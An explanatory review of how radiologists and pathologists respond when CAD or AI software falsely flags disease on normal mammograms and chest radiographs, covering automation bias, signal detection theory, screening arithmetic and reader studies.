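# How clinicians respond when AI reports a finding on an image that has none

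## False AI findings on normal images: terms and arithmetic

Radiologists and pathologists now read many medical images using software that reports its own findings. Some of these findings are false, meaning that the software reports disease in an image where the best available evidence shows none. A false finding does little damage if the clinician who also reads the image rejects it. Psychologists and radiologists have tested how often clinicians reject false findings and what makes them more or less likely to do so, first with older detection software and more recently with AI.

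An example from breast screening shows most of the problem. A woman with no symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The image is normal, though nobody knows that yet. An AI system has drawn a box around a small dense patch and given it a high suspicion score. The radiologist has to decide whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for more tests and possibly a biopsy, or send her home until the next round. The radiologist might have passed over the patch in a second without the box, but doing so now means overruling a system that sometimes catches cancers people miss. However, Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, list anxiety, delays in attending later screening and the cost of needless tests among the effects of a false alarm.

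The research spans two generations of software. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, describes traditional computer-aided detection (CAD) as rule-based, meaning that engineers specified in advance the shape, size or texture the system should pick out. Deep-learning systems learn the relevant features from large sets of example images. The output from both can look much the same to the reader, as a mark on the image or a score beside it, although newer systems also write sentences.

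### What lies under the mark

An image with no disease can still contain harmless anatomy that looks like disease. Overlapping breast tissue can form dense patches, and on a chest radiograph a nipple can cast a round shadow that resembles a lung nodule. When an AI system marks such anatomy, it makes a mistake that a person could also make. The reader has a real shape to judge, and sometimes only another test can show what it is.

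A box can also land on tissue where nothing stands out. Kunar and Watson tested this by taking normal mammograms from a public database and placing a red outline box at a random spot on a quarter of them. They told 40 people with no medical training that the boxes sometimes highlighted a cancer, then asked whether a mass was present. Participants reported masses more often on the images with boxes than on those without. These volunteers had learned the task minutes earlier and were far less skilled than radiologists, but the result shows that a false mark can mislead people even when it doesn't sit on something suspicious.

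In the remaining situation, the image is blank or missing, but a language model still describes disease in it (a "mirage"). The clinician has to notice that the model had no image to read, because looking harder at the marked spot won't help.

These situations ask for different kinds of checking, so a high rejection rate in one of them is poor evidence about the others.

### Automation bias and anchoring

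The usual definition of automation bias, from Mosier and colleagues, is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software). That is, people accept the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a false alert, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the AI drew a box on her image. An omission error is missing a problem that the system failed to flag, as when the radiologist overlooks a cancer that the AI left unmarked.

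The same tendency can produce both omission and commission errors, and a review of the older literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that imperfect decision aids do produce both. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared the two errors in people prescribing with computer alerts. Wrong support raised prescribing errors by 86.6% over a control condition with no support. Participants made 13.5% more omission than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant only for simple tasks with interruptions. These results only weakly support the expectation that commission errors are much rarer because a false alert, unlike a missing one, at least puts the disputed evidence in front of the reader.

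Brady and colleagues define automation bias a little differently, as a tendency to favour AI decisions over human ones, and they expect it to worsen when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. Readers may not favour AI in this way. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than from a colleague, though they might still follow wrong AI opinions too often.

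Counts of commission errors can include errors that the AI did not cause. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman after seeing a false mark might have recalled her anyway, because the same harmless patch looked suspicious to both the radiologist and the software. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, therefore count only cases where the first answer, given without any tool, was correct. Their commission-error rate is the share of those correct answers that become wrong after the agent is shown the false claim. Their pilot tested AI agents, not clinicians, but the same measure can be used for clinicians. However, it requires readers to commit to an answer before seeing the AI output, which may make them harder to sway than people who see the image and the mark together.

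Anchoring is a pull on judgment from a value seen beforehand, even when the value is wrong. A colleague's earlier report can cause it as well as an AI score, and its strength varies. Suppose a radiologist would have put the chance of cancer at 10%, sees an AI score of 80%, and settles on 30%. The radiologist has moved towards the AI's score without accepting it. If the radiologist recalls everyone above 20%, this shift causes a false recall, which an observer will record as a commission error. If the cut-off is 50%, the shift doesn't affect the recall figures. Studies can test for anchoring by varying the number shown, as *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* did by setting a displayed "AI content" figure at either 7% or 87%.

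*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, places anchoring and deference together at one end of a continuum. At that end, the AI output anchors the clinician's judgment, and the clinician gives way when the two disagree. At the other end, the clinician forms a view first and treats the output as one more piece of evidence. Sánchez presents these as poles of a continuum, not observed types of clinician.

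### A lower threshold or a different percept

Why would a box change a reader's answer? Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, allows two quite different routes.

The theory supposes that each image produces some strength of evidence for disease in the reader's mind. Cancers produce more of it than normal images on average, but the two distributions overlap, so any cut-off will miss some cancers or catch some healthy people, and usually both. The reader sets a criterion and calls disease whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two numbers then describe performance. The first, *d′*, is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations, or how well the reader tells diseased from healthy. The other, *c*, gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them. With *H* for the proportion of diseased images called positive, *F*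 for the proportion of healthy images called positive, and *z* for the conversion of a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A negative *c* means a readiness to call disease. (Psychologists often call *d′* "sensitivity". As *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* warns, in medicine that word means *H*, the share of diseased cases called positive, and it has the medical meaning throughout what follows.)

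Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example from face recognition that applies directly to radiology. One observer has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, while another has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a *d′* of 2.0, and they differ only in their criterion, *c*, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second. A radiologist who moved from the first criterion to the second would catch 14 more of every 100 cancers and recall 34 more of every 100 healthy women, with no change in the ability to tell them apart.

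So a false finding may lower the radiologist's threshold for recall. The patch looks as ordinary as before, but the radiologist now needs less evidence to recall the patient. This can be reasonable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to advice-taking and finds that leaning towards acceptance improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, while a neutral attitude is best when the two are similarly accurate. A false finding may also change what the radiologist perceives. The box may draw attention to a spot the radiologist would have skipped, or make the patch inside it look denser or more irregular.

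Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a text message such as "Cancer Present" beside the mammogram. Across four experiments, 152 untrained participants each read 300 images, 30 of them with a cancer, and a false message accompanied 90 of the 270 normal ones. The message increased false alarms and shifted the criterion substantially, but had no reliable overall effect on *d′*. In Kunar and Watson's work with boxes, from the same laboratory, *d′* was lower when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box. This difference suggests but does not establish that text shifts the threshold and boxes alter perception.

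The fall in *d′* doesn't prove that the box made normal tissue look more diseased. The box condition also included images with a cancer outside the box, so *d′* could have fallen because participants stopped searching and missed those cancers. Nor does a shift in *c* prove that the decision rule changed. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* by simulating observers of a visual illusion who judged whether a line was long or short. Fins at the ends made every line look 13% longer or 13% shorter, but the rule was always to say "long" above 6 cm. The effect was therefore purely perceptual, yet it changed *c* and left *d′* the same. This happens because *c* measures the criterion's position relative to the two distributions, so it changes when both distributions shift together, even if the rule stays the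 same.

Witt and colleagues allow an exception for tasks in which the no-signal trials contain nothing that the manipulation could distort. A normal mammogram hardly qualifies, because it is full of tissue that might look worse to someone who has just read "Cancer Present". So Patterson and Kunar's result is compatible with either route.

Asking readers separately what they see and what they would do gives better evidence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents (doctors in specialist training), did this for breast imaging. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image is, and separately chose how to manage the patient. Among cases where the AI estimate was wrong but the resident still gave the right category, the resident changed the management to follow the AI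 in 19.4%. These residents had apparently read the image correctly but then followed the AI on management. The reverse pattern, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations.

Perception may also play a part. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a category were split roughly evenly among those who said the AI had pointed out something they overlooked, those who said they trusted it over their own first judgment, and those who gave other or unclear reasons. Self-reports are weak evidence about mechanism, but these make it unlikely that a single mechanism explains all the changes.

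### Why most alerts in screening are false

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. An AI system reads every mammogram with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags nine in ten of the women who have cancer and one in ten of those who don't.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| No cancer | 994 | 8,946 | 9,940 |
| Total | 1,048 | 8,952 | 10,000 |

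Of 1,048 alerts, 54 (about 5%) are true. The system classifies nine images in ten correctly, but most of its alerts are false because healthy women far outnumber the others. Perfect sensitivity would barely raise the share of true alerts (60 of 1,054). Raising specificity to 98% would help much more, cutting false alerts to 199 and making about one alert in five true.

The 60 cancers are a realistic figure. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography, screening found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 6.4 with AI support, according to Sánchez. Recall rates in the trial's interim analysis were about 2%. A radiologist who recalled every woman flagged by the system in the example would recall more than 10%. To stay near 2%, or 200 women, radiologists would have to dismiss at least four alerts in five. Rejecting false findings is then most of what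 a screening radiologist does with such a system, and even a low rate of failure has a lot of images to work on. The harm comes to:

**extra false recalls = disease-free images × false-alert rate × change in the chance of recall when an alert is shown**

If an alert raises a healthy woman's chance of recall by 5 percentage points, there would be about 50 extra false recalls in the example (9,940 × 0.10 × 0.05). The false-positive rate in both arms of MASAI's interim analysis was 1.5%, which would mean about 149 false recalls among 9,940 healthy women. A 5-point increase would add about a third to that number, and a 15-point increase would about double it.

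The first two terms are easy to obtain once we know which images show cancer. The last is hard because it is a causal effect, the chance of recall for an image with the alert minus the chance for the same image without it. Comparing flagged with unflagged women in a clinic's records exaggerates this effect, because AI systems tend to flag harmless anatomy that looks like cancer, and radiologists would recall more of those women even without the software.

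The formula also leaves out what silence does. If the absence of an alert reassures radiologists and lowers the chance of recall by half a point among the 8,946 healthy women without one, about 45 false recalls disappear, nearly cancelling the 50. A screening programme could thus show a steady recall rate while false alerts were misleading its readers every day. Specificity in MASAI was 98.5% in both arms, which fits that story and also fits the simpler one in which false alerts moved hardly anybody. (The AI arm also cut the reading workload by 44%, so alerts were not the only difference between the arms.)

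### How a reader study works

Researchers estimate the causal term with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose true status the researchers know, usually with and without AI. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists read breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. With AI, their average sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 79.2%, and specificity stayed about the same. For one cancer that the AI had marked, 8 of the 18 radiologists would have recalled the woman without AI and 15 with it, an increase of 39 percentage points. The harm formula uses the same two proportions, but for a normal image with a false mark.

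Many such studies use a crossover design, in which every clinician reads every image with and without AI, half of them starting with AI and half without. Each reader serves as their own control, so a naturally strict or lenient reader does not distort the comparison. A washout interval, commonly several weeks, separates the two sessions so that readers' memory of the images can fade. The AI's position in the workflow also matters, and a result from one arrangement may not hold for another. Brady and colleagues distinguish concurrent reading, where the output is on screen from the start, from second-reader use, where the clinician first reads the image without AI.

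At 6 cancers per 1,000, an ordinary sample with 60 cancers would require 10,000 readings per radiologist, so researchers use enriched test sets with far more disease than radiologists see in practice. On 200 images, half with cancer, the system from the example produces 90 true alerts and 10 false ones. Trusting its alerts is therefore a good policy in the test, though it would be a terrible one in the clinic. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* discusses how readers' criteria also change with the frequency of disease, and Patterson and Kunar cite a model in which people demand more evidence when targets are rare. Both points suggest that enriched sets overstate how readily a screening radiologist would accept a false mark. Fatigue and a long worklist make radiologists more likely to accept one in practice, and these calculations can't show which effect is larger.

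Real systems also make too few errors for a small experiment, and those errors rarely fall where researchers need them. Many researchers therefore simulate the AI, writing the output themselves and presenting it as the software's. This lets them put a false mark on an image for half the readers and leave it off for the rest, which is the comparison needed for the formula. But a random box may land where no trained system would put one, and readers who see too many absurd errors may stop believing any of the output. Patterson and Kunar's participants saw 110 messages reporting cancer, of which 20 were true. They called cancer on about 50 of the 300 images, so on average they must have dismissed more than half of the messages, even though the messages raised their false-alarm rate.

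A high rejection rate is also ambiguous on its own. *Beyond AI advice* treats following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. A reader who dismisses every false mark therefore has no false alarms, but may be either discerning or ignoring the software. These possibilities can be distinguished only by how the reader responds to true marks, so a study that shows only false marks cannot measure how well readers tell the two kinds of mark apart.

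These counts assume that the normal images really are normal. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but clinicians don't biopsy a normal-looking breast to show that it has none. Researchers instead rely on a reference standard: follow-up with no cancer before the next screening round, a CT scan to check a chest radiograph, or the judgement of an expert panel, which is less certain. Follow-up is also imperfect. In MASAI, between 1.5 and 1.8 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, and some of those tumours may have been present but barely visible on the earlier image. An AI mark on one of them would have looked false at the time. In the worked example, that rate gives at most 18 women, so even if the system had flagged all of them, they would make up less than 2% of its 994 false alerts.

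## Computer-aided detection marks on normal mammograms

Computer-aided detection reached ordinary breast clinics after June 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, a system that marked regions of interest on routine screening mammograms. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, staff digitised the X-ray films and the radiologist made a preliminary interpretation before the software added its marks. Later versions used a triangle for suspected calcifications (specks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer) and an asterisk for a suspected mass.

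*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) describes two rules for using CAD with digital mammograms. Radiologists had to interpret the images before seeing any marks, and they were not to dismiss a suspicious finding because the software had left it unmarked. A radiologist who followed both rules could add recalls after seeing the marks but not cancel any, so CAD could only lower specificity or leave it unchanged.

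Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 the share had reached 74%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, cite surveys in which just over 90% of mammography sites used CAD in both 2011 and 2016.

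### How often CAD marked normal mammograms

The software marked roughly four in five normal mammograms. Schwartz and colleagues counted the marks on 1,832 routine screens from one cancer centre and found an average of 2.8 per screen, with no marks on 22%. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 experiment, found the same average, and the software marked 73 of its 89 cancer-free cases (82%). In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* (Mayo, Kent and colleagues, 2019), it marked 200 of 242 such cases (83%).

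The makers knew about the problem early. Beudamed's *P970058 S002*, a regulatory record, shows that the FDA approved new ImageChecker software in January 1999 because it "significantly reduces extraneous marks". But a Texas clinic using version 2.0 still had 2.8 marks per woman in 2000, and so did the mammograms that Schwartz and colleagues took from 2011 to 2014. (Film had given way to digital images in between, so the equal averages may be partly luck.)

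Many of these marks were easy to dismiss. Mayo and colleagues show marks on a harmless lymph node near the armpit and on calcium in an artery wall, both common sights on a mammogram. They also ran a newer deep-learning system on the same images. It put false marks on 52% of the cancer-free cases and averaged 0.29 false marks per image, compared with 0.92 for the older system. Both systems marked all three cancers in the set, but three cancers are too few to compare the systems' sensitivity.

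Mayo and colleagues suggest that fewer false marks could mean fewer false recalls. The radiologists who originally read these mammograms had seen the older system's marks. They recalled 7.5% of the healthy women with at least one mark (15 of 200) and 7.1% of those without (3 of 42). These rates give no indication that the marks prompted recalls, but with only 18 recalls, a real effect could easily go undetected. No radiologist read with the newer system, so the comparison between the two systems can't show how readers would respond to the newer one's marks.

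### A clinic where radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks

Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey published an early prospective study of CAD in 2001. Over one year, two radiologists at a clinic in Plano, Texas, read the mammograms of 12,860 women, first without CAD marks and then with them. They rejected 97.4% of the marks. Nover and colleagues report that the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49.

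Freer told a conference that the software averaged 0.7 marks per film, or 2.8 per woman, according to *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. That makes about 36,000 marks in the year. The increase of 1.2 percentage points in recall represents about 154 more women recalled, of whom eight had cancer. The marks therefore led to roughly 146 false recalls, or one for every 250 marks.

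About 5% of these extra recalls found a cancer, about the same rate as for the roughly 840 recalls the radiologists made before looking at the marks. At this clinic, at least, the radiologists seem to have been about as good at deciding which marks to follow up as they were with their own suspicions.

The study design may overstate CAD's benefit, though. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, pointed out at the same conference that the radiologists may have tended to overlook calcifications because they knew CAD was good at finding them. In that case, radiologists working without CAD would have found some of the cancers credited to it, and made some of the recalls.

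### Lower specificity across seven facilities

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a much larger and less favourable study in 2007. They linked mammography records from 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado to cancer registries. The records covered 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. They counted a woman as cancer-free if the registries showed no breast cancer within a year of her screen. Seven facilities started using ImageChecker during those years, and six of them used it for every screen.

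| | Never used CAD | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 screens | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

At the seven facilities, specificity fell by three percentage points and biopsies rose by 19.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not, and the cancer detection rate barely changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and often grows slowly, rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers found, which fits with the software's strength in marking calcifications. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer.

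Applying the formulas from signal detection theory to the before-and-after figures gives a *d′* of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after it, while *c* drops from 0.22 to 0.07. This looks like a lower threshold for recall, with no change in how well the radiologists told cancers from normal tissue. Fenton and colleagues, however, found that accuracy was worse with CAD when they used a statistical model to compare use with non-use across all the facilities. They estimated that the probability of a reader ranking a mammogram with cancer above one without was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. A lower threshold alone would not reduce that probability. But radiologists read only 156 cancers with CAD in this study, and the confidence interval for sensitivity allows a *d′* from about 1.9 to 2.4. With so few cancers, the data are unlikely to show whether CAD only lowered the threshold or also made radiologists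 worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

The specificity result is based on far more women, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison without random assignment. Anything else that changed at the seven facilities when CAD arrived would look like an effect of CAD. The women and radiologists were similar in both periods, and the fall in specificity remained after adjustment for their characteristics and those of the facilities. But the adjustment did not include the calendar year, so a general rise in recalls over time could account for part of the fall. Fenton and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could explain the association.

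Two other objections are weaker. The first is that the seven facilities started with higher specificity than the other 36, so their specificity might have drifted back towards the average anyway. But it fell further than that, from one percentage point above the others to two points below. Critics also worried that radiologists need time to adjust to CAD, as AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported. When Fenton and colleagues excluded the first three months of CAD use at each facility, the association with lower specificity became slightly stronger. Three months may still be too short, and the average facility in the study had used CAD for only 18 months.

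### How both results can be true

If radiologists reject nearly every mark, it seems odd that specificity should fall by three points. The explanation is the sheer number of marks. After CAD arrived, radiologists at Fenton's seven facilities read 31,030 mammograms from women without cancer, and three percent of those is about 930 extra false recalls. Suppose that 83% of these mammograms carried a mark, the rate in Mayo and colleagues' sample. Then there were about 25,750 marked mammograms, and the 930 extra recalls are 3.6% of them:

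**930 ÷ (31,030 × 0.83) ≈ 0.036**

The radiologists could therefore have produced the entire fall by changing their decision on only one marked mammogram in 28. At 2.8 marks per screen, that is about one extra recall for every 93 marks, which is consistent with a rejection rate above 97%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different software versions, clinics and years. It also assumes that the marks caused the whole fall, which the study could not establish.

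Even so, the share of healthy women recalled rose by nearly a third, from 9.8% to 12.8%.

The rejection rate is also a poor measure of how much the marks influence radiologists. Radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's clinic accepted 2.6% of 36,000 marks, or about 940, but recalled only about 154 more women. Most of the accepted marks must have been on findings the radiologists were already recalling, or have marked the same finding on a second view.

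### Later studies of routine use

Fenton and colleagues repeated their work with 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. In 2011 they again found lower specificity with CAD and no improvement in detection, Radiology Today reported. They then examined Medicare records covering 409,459 mammograms from women aged 67 to 89 in *Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection*. In that study, CAD use was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ and more follow-up tests, but also with diagnosis of invasive cancers at an earlier stage, according to Health Imaging.

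In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published the largest comparison of digital mammography with and without CAD, and did not find the apparent effect on false recalls seen earlier. Radiologists had read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and the recall rates were 8.7% and 9.1%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

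The fall in specificity may have disappeared because radiologists, who were used to CAD by then, had learned to discount its marks. Most clinics had also moved from film to digital images. Another possibility is that the fall in 2007 reflected a general drift in recall rates. Fenton and colleagues had followed facilities through the change, while Lehman and colleagues compared groups of mammograms from the same period, where one would expect the effect of such a drift to go away. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

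Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their specificity hardly differed, but their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This drop would be expected if radiologists took the absence of a mark as reassurance, despite the rule against doing so. That reassurance could also have prevented some false recalls, offsetting any that marks caused and leaving specificity almost unchanged. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup, and the radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult cases.

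Other studies were more favourable to CAD. The randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two radiologists reading the same mammogram. But the trial compared CAD with a second person, so it can't isolate the effect of the marks on one reader. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* describes a San Francisco practice where nine radiologists recorded their decisions on 105,336 screening exams before looking at the marks. Recall was 5.8% without CAD and 6.5% with it, and the software alone accounted for nine of 341 cancers. In Freer and Ulissey's clinic, it had accounted for eight of 49.

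In a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), Nishikawa argued that most CAD studies were invalid. On this view, a clinic should expect CAD to find some cancers earlier, but not to raise the total number found. A cancer found one round early is missing from the next round, so the yearly count can stay level even if the software is helping. This is a good reason not to conclude from the flat detection rates in Fenton's and Lehman's studies that CAD doesn't help. But it doesn't account for lower specificity, and Nishikawa accepted that well-run studies show a modest rise in recalls. Taylor and Potts also found a significant increase in recalls when they pooled ten screening studies in 2008.

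### The same marks in reader studies

Reader studies avoid the problem of changing clinics, but they don't agree with each other either.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported the largest effect. Its 19 radiologists recalled 16.9% of cancer-free cases in conventional readings and 23.9% in readings with CAD, and every radiologist's overall recall rate rose. If all the extra recalls were of marked cases, the radiologists changed their decision on about 8.5% of the marked cases, more than twice the rate worked out above for Fenton's facilities. They also identified 42.1% of cancers with CAD, compared with 32.2% in conventional readings. A quarter of the cases had cancers that earlier readers had passed as negative, and radiologists who know they are looking for subtle cancers may well be more willing to recall a case because of a faint, marked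 patch.

Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD* describes an experiment with an even higher share of cancers. Two groups of 14 and 15 radiologists read 300 cases each, half of them with cancer, but neither of two CAD systems significantly changed overall sensitivity or specificity. So a high share of cancers does not by itself make radiologists accept false marks.

### Whether false marks teach radiologists to ignore true ones

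Radiologists have good reason to give a single CAD mark very little weight. In Freer and Ulissey's study, the software marked 40 of the 49 cancers. Even if it marked each of them on two films, only about one mark in 450 was on a cancer, and about one in 2,250 was on one of the eight cancers that the radiologists had missed. Radiologists who check thousands of marks and find nothing may start to dismiss them too quickly, including the few that are on cancers.

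To test how radiologists used correct marks, Nishikawa's group had eight readers rate 300 cases, 66 of them with cancer, before and after seeing the CAD marks. The readers ignored most of the roughly 600 false marks. Recalls among the 234 normal cases rose from 76 to 85, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. But the readers also dismissed most of the correct marks, 70% in the results presented in 2006 and 71% in the final paper, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), *Clinically missed cancer*. Sensitivity rose only from 58% to 64%.

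The radiologists were still selective, so the 71% does not show blanket distrust. They had initially passed 158 normal cases, and the marks led them to recall nine of these, or about 6%. When a mark correctly identified a cancer they had missed, they accepted it about 30% of the time. Treating the 6% as *F* and the 30% as *H* gives a *d′* of roughly 1, which is imprecise because some of the 158 cases had no marks. The radiologists could therefore tell correct marks from false ones to some extent, and they required a lot of evidence before changing their minds.

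Radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible on two views but CAD had marked it on only one. Doubting such marks is reasonable, since a shadow from overlapping tissue often shows on just one view. But the software often marked real masses on only one view too, including 65% of masses in a second study described in the same article. The radiologists may therefore have rejected true marks because they resembled the usual false ones, not because they had stopped looking at marks.

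Reading times also suggest that radiologists keep looking at the marks. Schwartz and colleagues timed ten radiologists during ordinary weekend work, when interruptions were few. Each extra mark added 4.35% to the median reading time, so a mammogram that took 120 seconds without marks would take about 125 with one. The increase showed no sign of levelling off, although few mammograms had a large number of marks. This counts against what the researchers had suspected from their own experience, that radiologists disregard marks when there are many. However, images that attract many marks may be harder to read, so the extra time may not have been spent on the marks themselves.

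None of these studies varied how often the software was wrong, so none can show that false marks cause the distrust. Bin Zheng and colleagues came closest in 2001. Seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms without marks and with each of four sets of marks. In each set, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and made either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance, but performance fell as the marks became less accurate. With worse marks, the radiologists also missed more of the abnormalities in unmarked areas.

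The radiologists' reading of unmarked areas got worse when the marks were bad, which should not have happened if they had simply ignored those marks. Checking false marks may have left less attention for the rest of the image, or the radiologists may still have treated unmarked areas as safer than they were. Either way, false marks can do harm even when the reader rejects every one of them. This is a reason to limit the number of marks or show them only on request, regardless of any effect on recalls.

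Radiologists' distrust extends beyond software that makes thousands of false marks. DOTmed reported that in a Stockholm trial with about 55,000 women, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by a newer AI system and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

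## False "abnormal" labels on chest radiographs

Radiologists may respond differently to software whose alerts, unlike CAD marks, are usually right. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists at Brown University a simulated AI whose "abnormal" labels were correct about five times in six. The radiologists agreed with most of the false labels, although they would have made many of the same mistakes without AI.

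### A simulated AI and a cover story

Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 frontal chest radiographs in four sessions at least a month apart. For each image, they said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan and how confident they were. Half of the patients had a single, biopsy-confirmed lung cancer. CT scans taken within two weeks of the radiograph showed no nodule or mass in the other 45. CT reveals nodules too faint to see on a radiograph, so there is little doubt that these 45 images were free of cancer.

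Michael Atalay, a chest radiologist and co-author, made up the AI's output. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the top right corner of each image, and the experimenter also read the result aloud over a video call. Of the 90 labels, 78 were correct. Eight normal images had a false "abnormal" label and four cancers had a false "normal" one, so the simulated AI had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%.

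The first session had no AI. In two of the others, the radiologists saw only the labels, and the experimenter told them in one session that the AI results would be saved and in the other that they would not. In the last session, the experimenter again said the results would be saved, and a box outlined the suspicious region on every image labeled "abnormal". The labels were the same in all three AI sessions.

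Bernstein and colleagues gave the radiologists a cover story, because radiologists who know that someone is testing their response to bad advice will probably look out for it. The researchers said they were evaluating several AI programs, with a different program in each session. They said each program scored above 0.85 on a common accuracy measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which was true of the simulated output. They also said that the images came from smokers aged 55 to 75, and that they would compare the radiologists' performance with that of their colleagues, although they did not do so. The radiologists did not know that half of the patients had cancer.

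One radiologist did not fully believe the story and guessed that the experimenter might be studying the readers' behaviour. This radiologist also hadn't noticed whether the results were to be kept or deleted. Bernstein and colleagues excluded the radiologist from the analysis, which is defensible because an instruction can't affect someone who missed it. But suspicious readers may be the most likely to resist a false label, and the exclusion left only five readers. All six radiologists also co-wrote the paper, so they were not a random sample of the profession.

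### Half the readings were wrong without AI

The false-positive rates below are for the eight normal images with a false "abnormal" label.

| Condition | Readings that called for a CT scan | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 19.4–82.3% |
| Label, result kept | 86.0% | 67.5–94.8% |
| Label, result deleted | 80.5% | 59.0–92.2% |
| Label and box, result kept | 80.5% | 52.7–93.8% |

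Five radiologists each read eight images, so each row covers 40 decisions. The number of needless CT requests therefore rose from about 20 to between 32 and 34.

At baseline, without AI, the radiologists asked for a scan on these images 51.4% of the time. Some of the images probably contained harmless anatomy that looked like a nodule. The radiologists may also have been unusually ready to order scans, because they had no side view or clinical history, they believed that every patient was an older smoker, and a needless scan had no consequences for anyone. Either way, these were doubtful images that a radiologist would not ordinarily clear at a glance.

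Without the AI label, the radiologists were correct in only about 49 of every 100 readings. That number fell by 35, or roughly 70%, when the label was to be kept, and by about 60% in the other two AI conditions. These are net figures, because some decisions will also have changed by chance. In Nishikawa's experiment with CAD, the marks led readers to reverse only about 6% of their correct decisions to pass a normal mammogram. The difference is consistent with readers giving more weight to software that is usually right, though the doubtful images must also have contributed.

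Bernstein and colleagues suggest that wrong AI does more harm in practice than in their study, because they put the false labels on cases that radiologists were likely to get right. This was true of the four cancers, which radiologists missed 2.7% of the time without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time with a false "normal" label, depending on the condition. But they misread the eight normal images half the time even without AI. So the evidence that radiologists will abandon an easy, correct reading comes from the cancer cases. The results for the normal images show that a false "abnormal" label can lead radiologists to misread a doubtful image, but the effect on a plainly normal radiograph could be much smaller.

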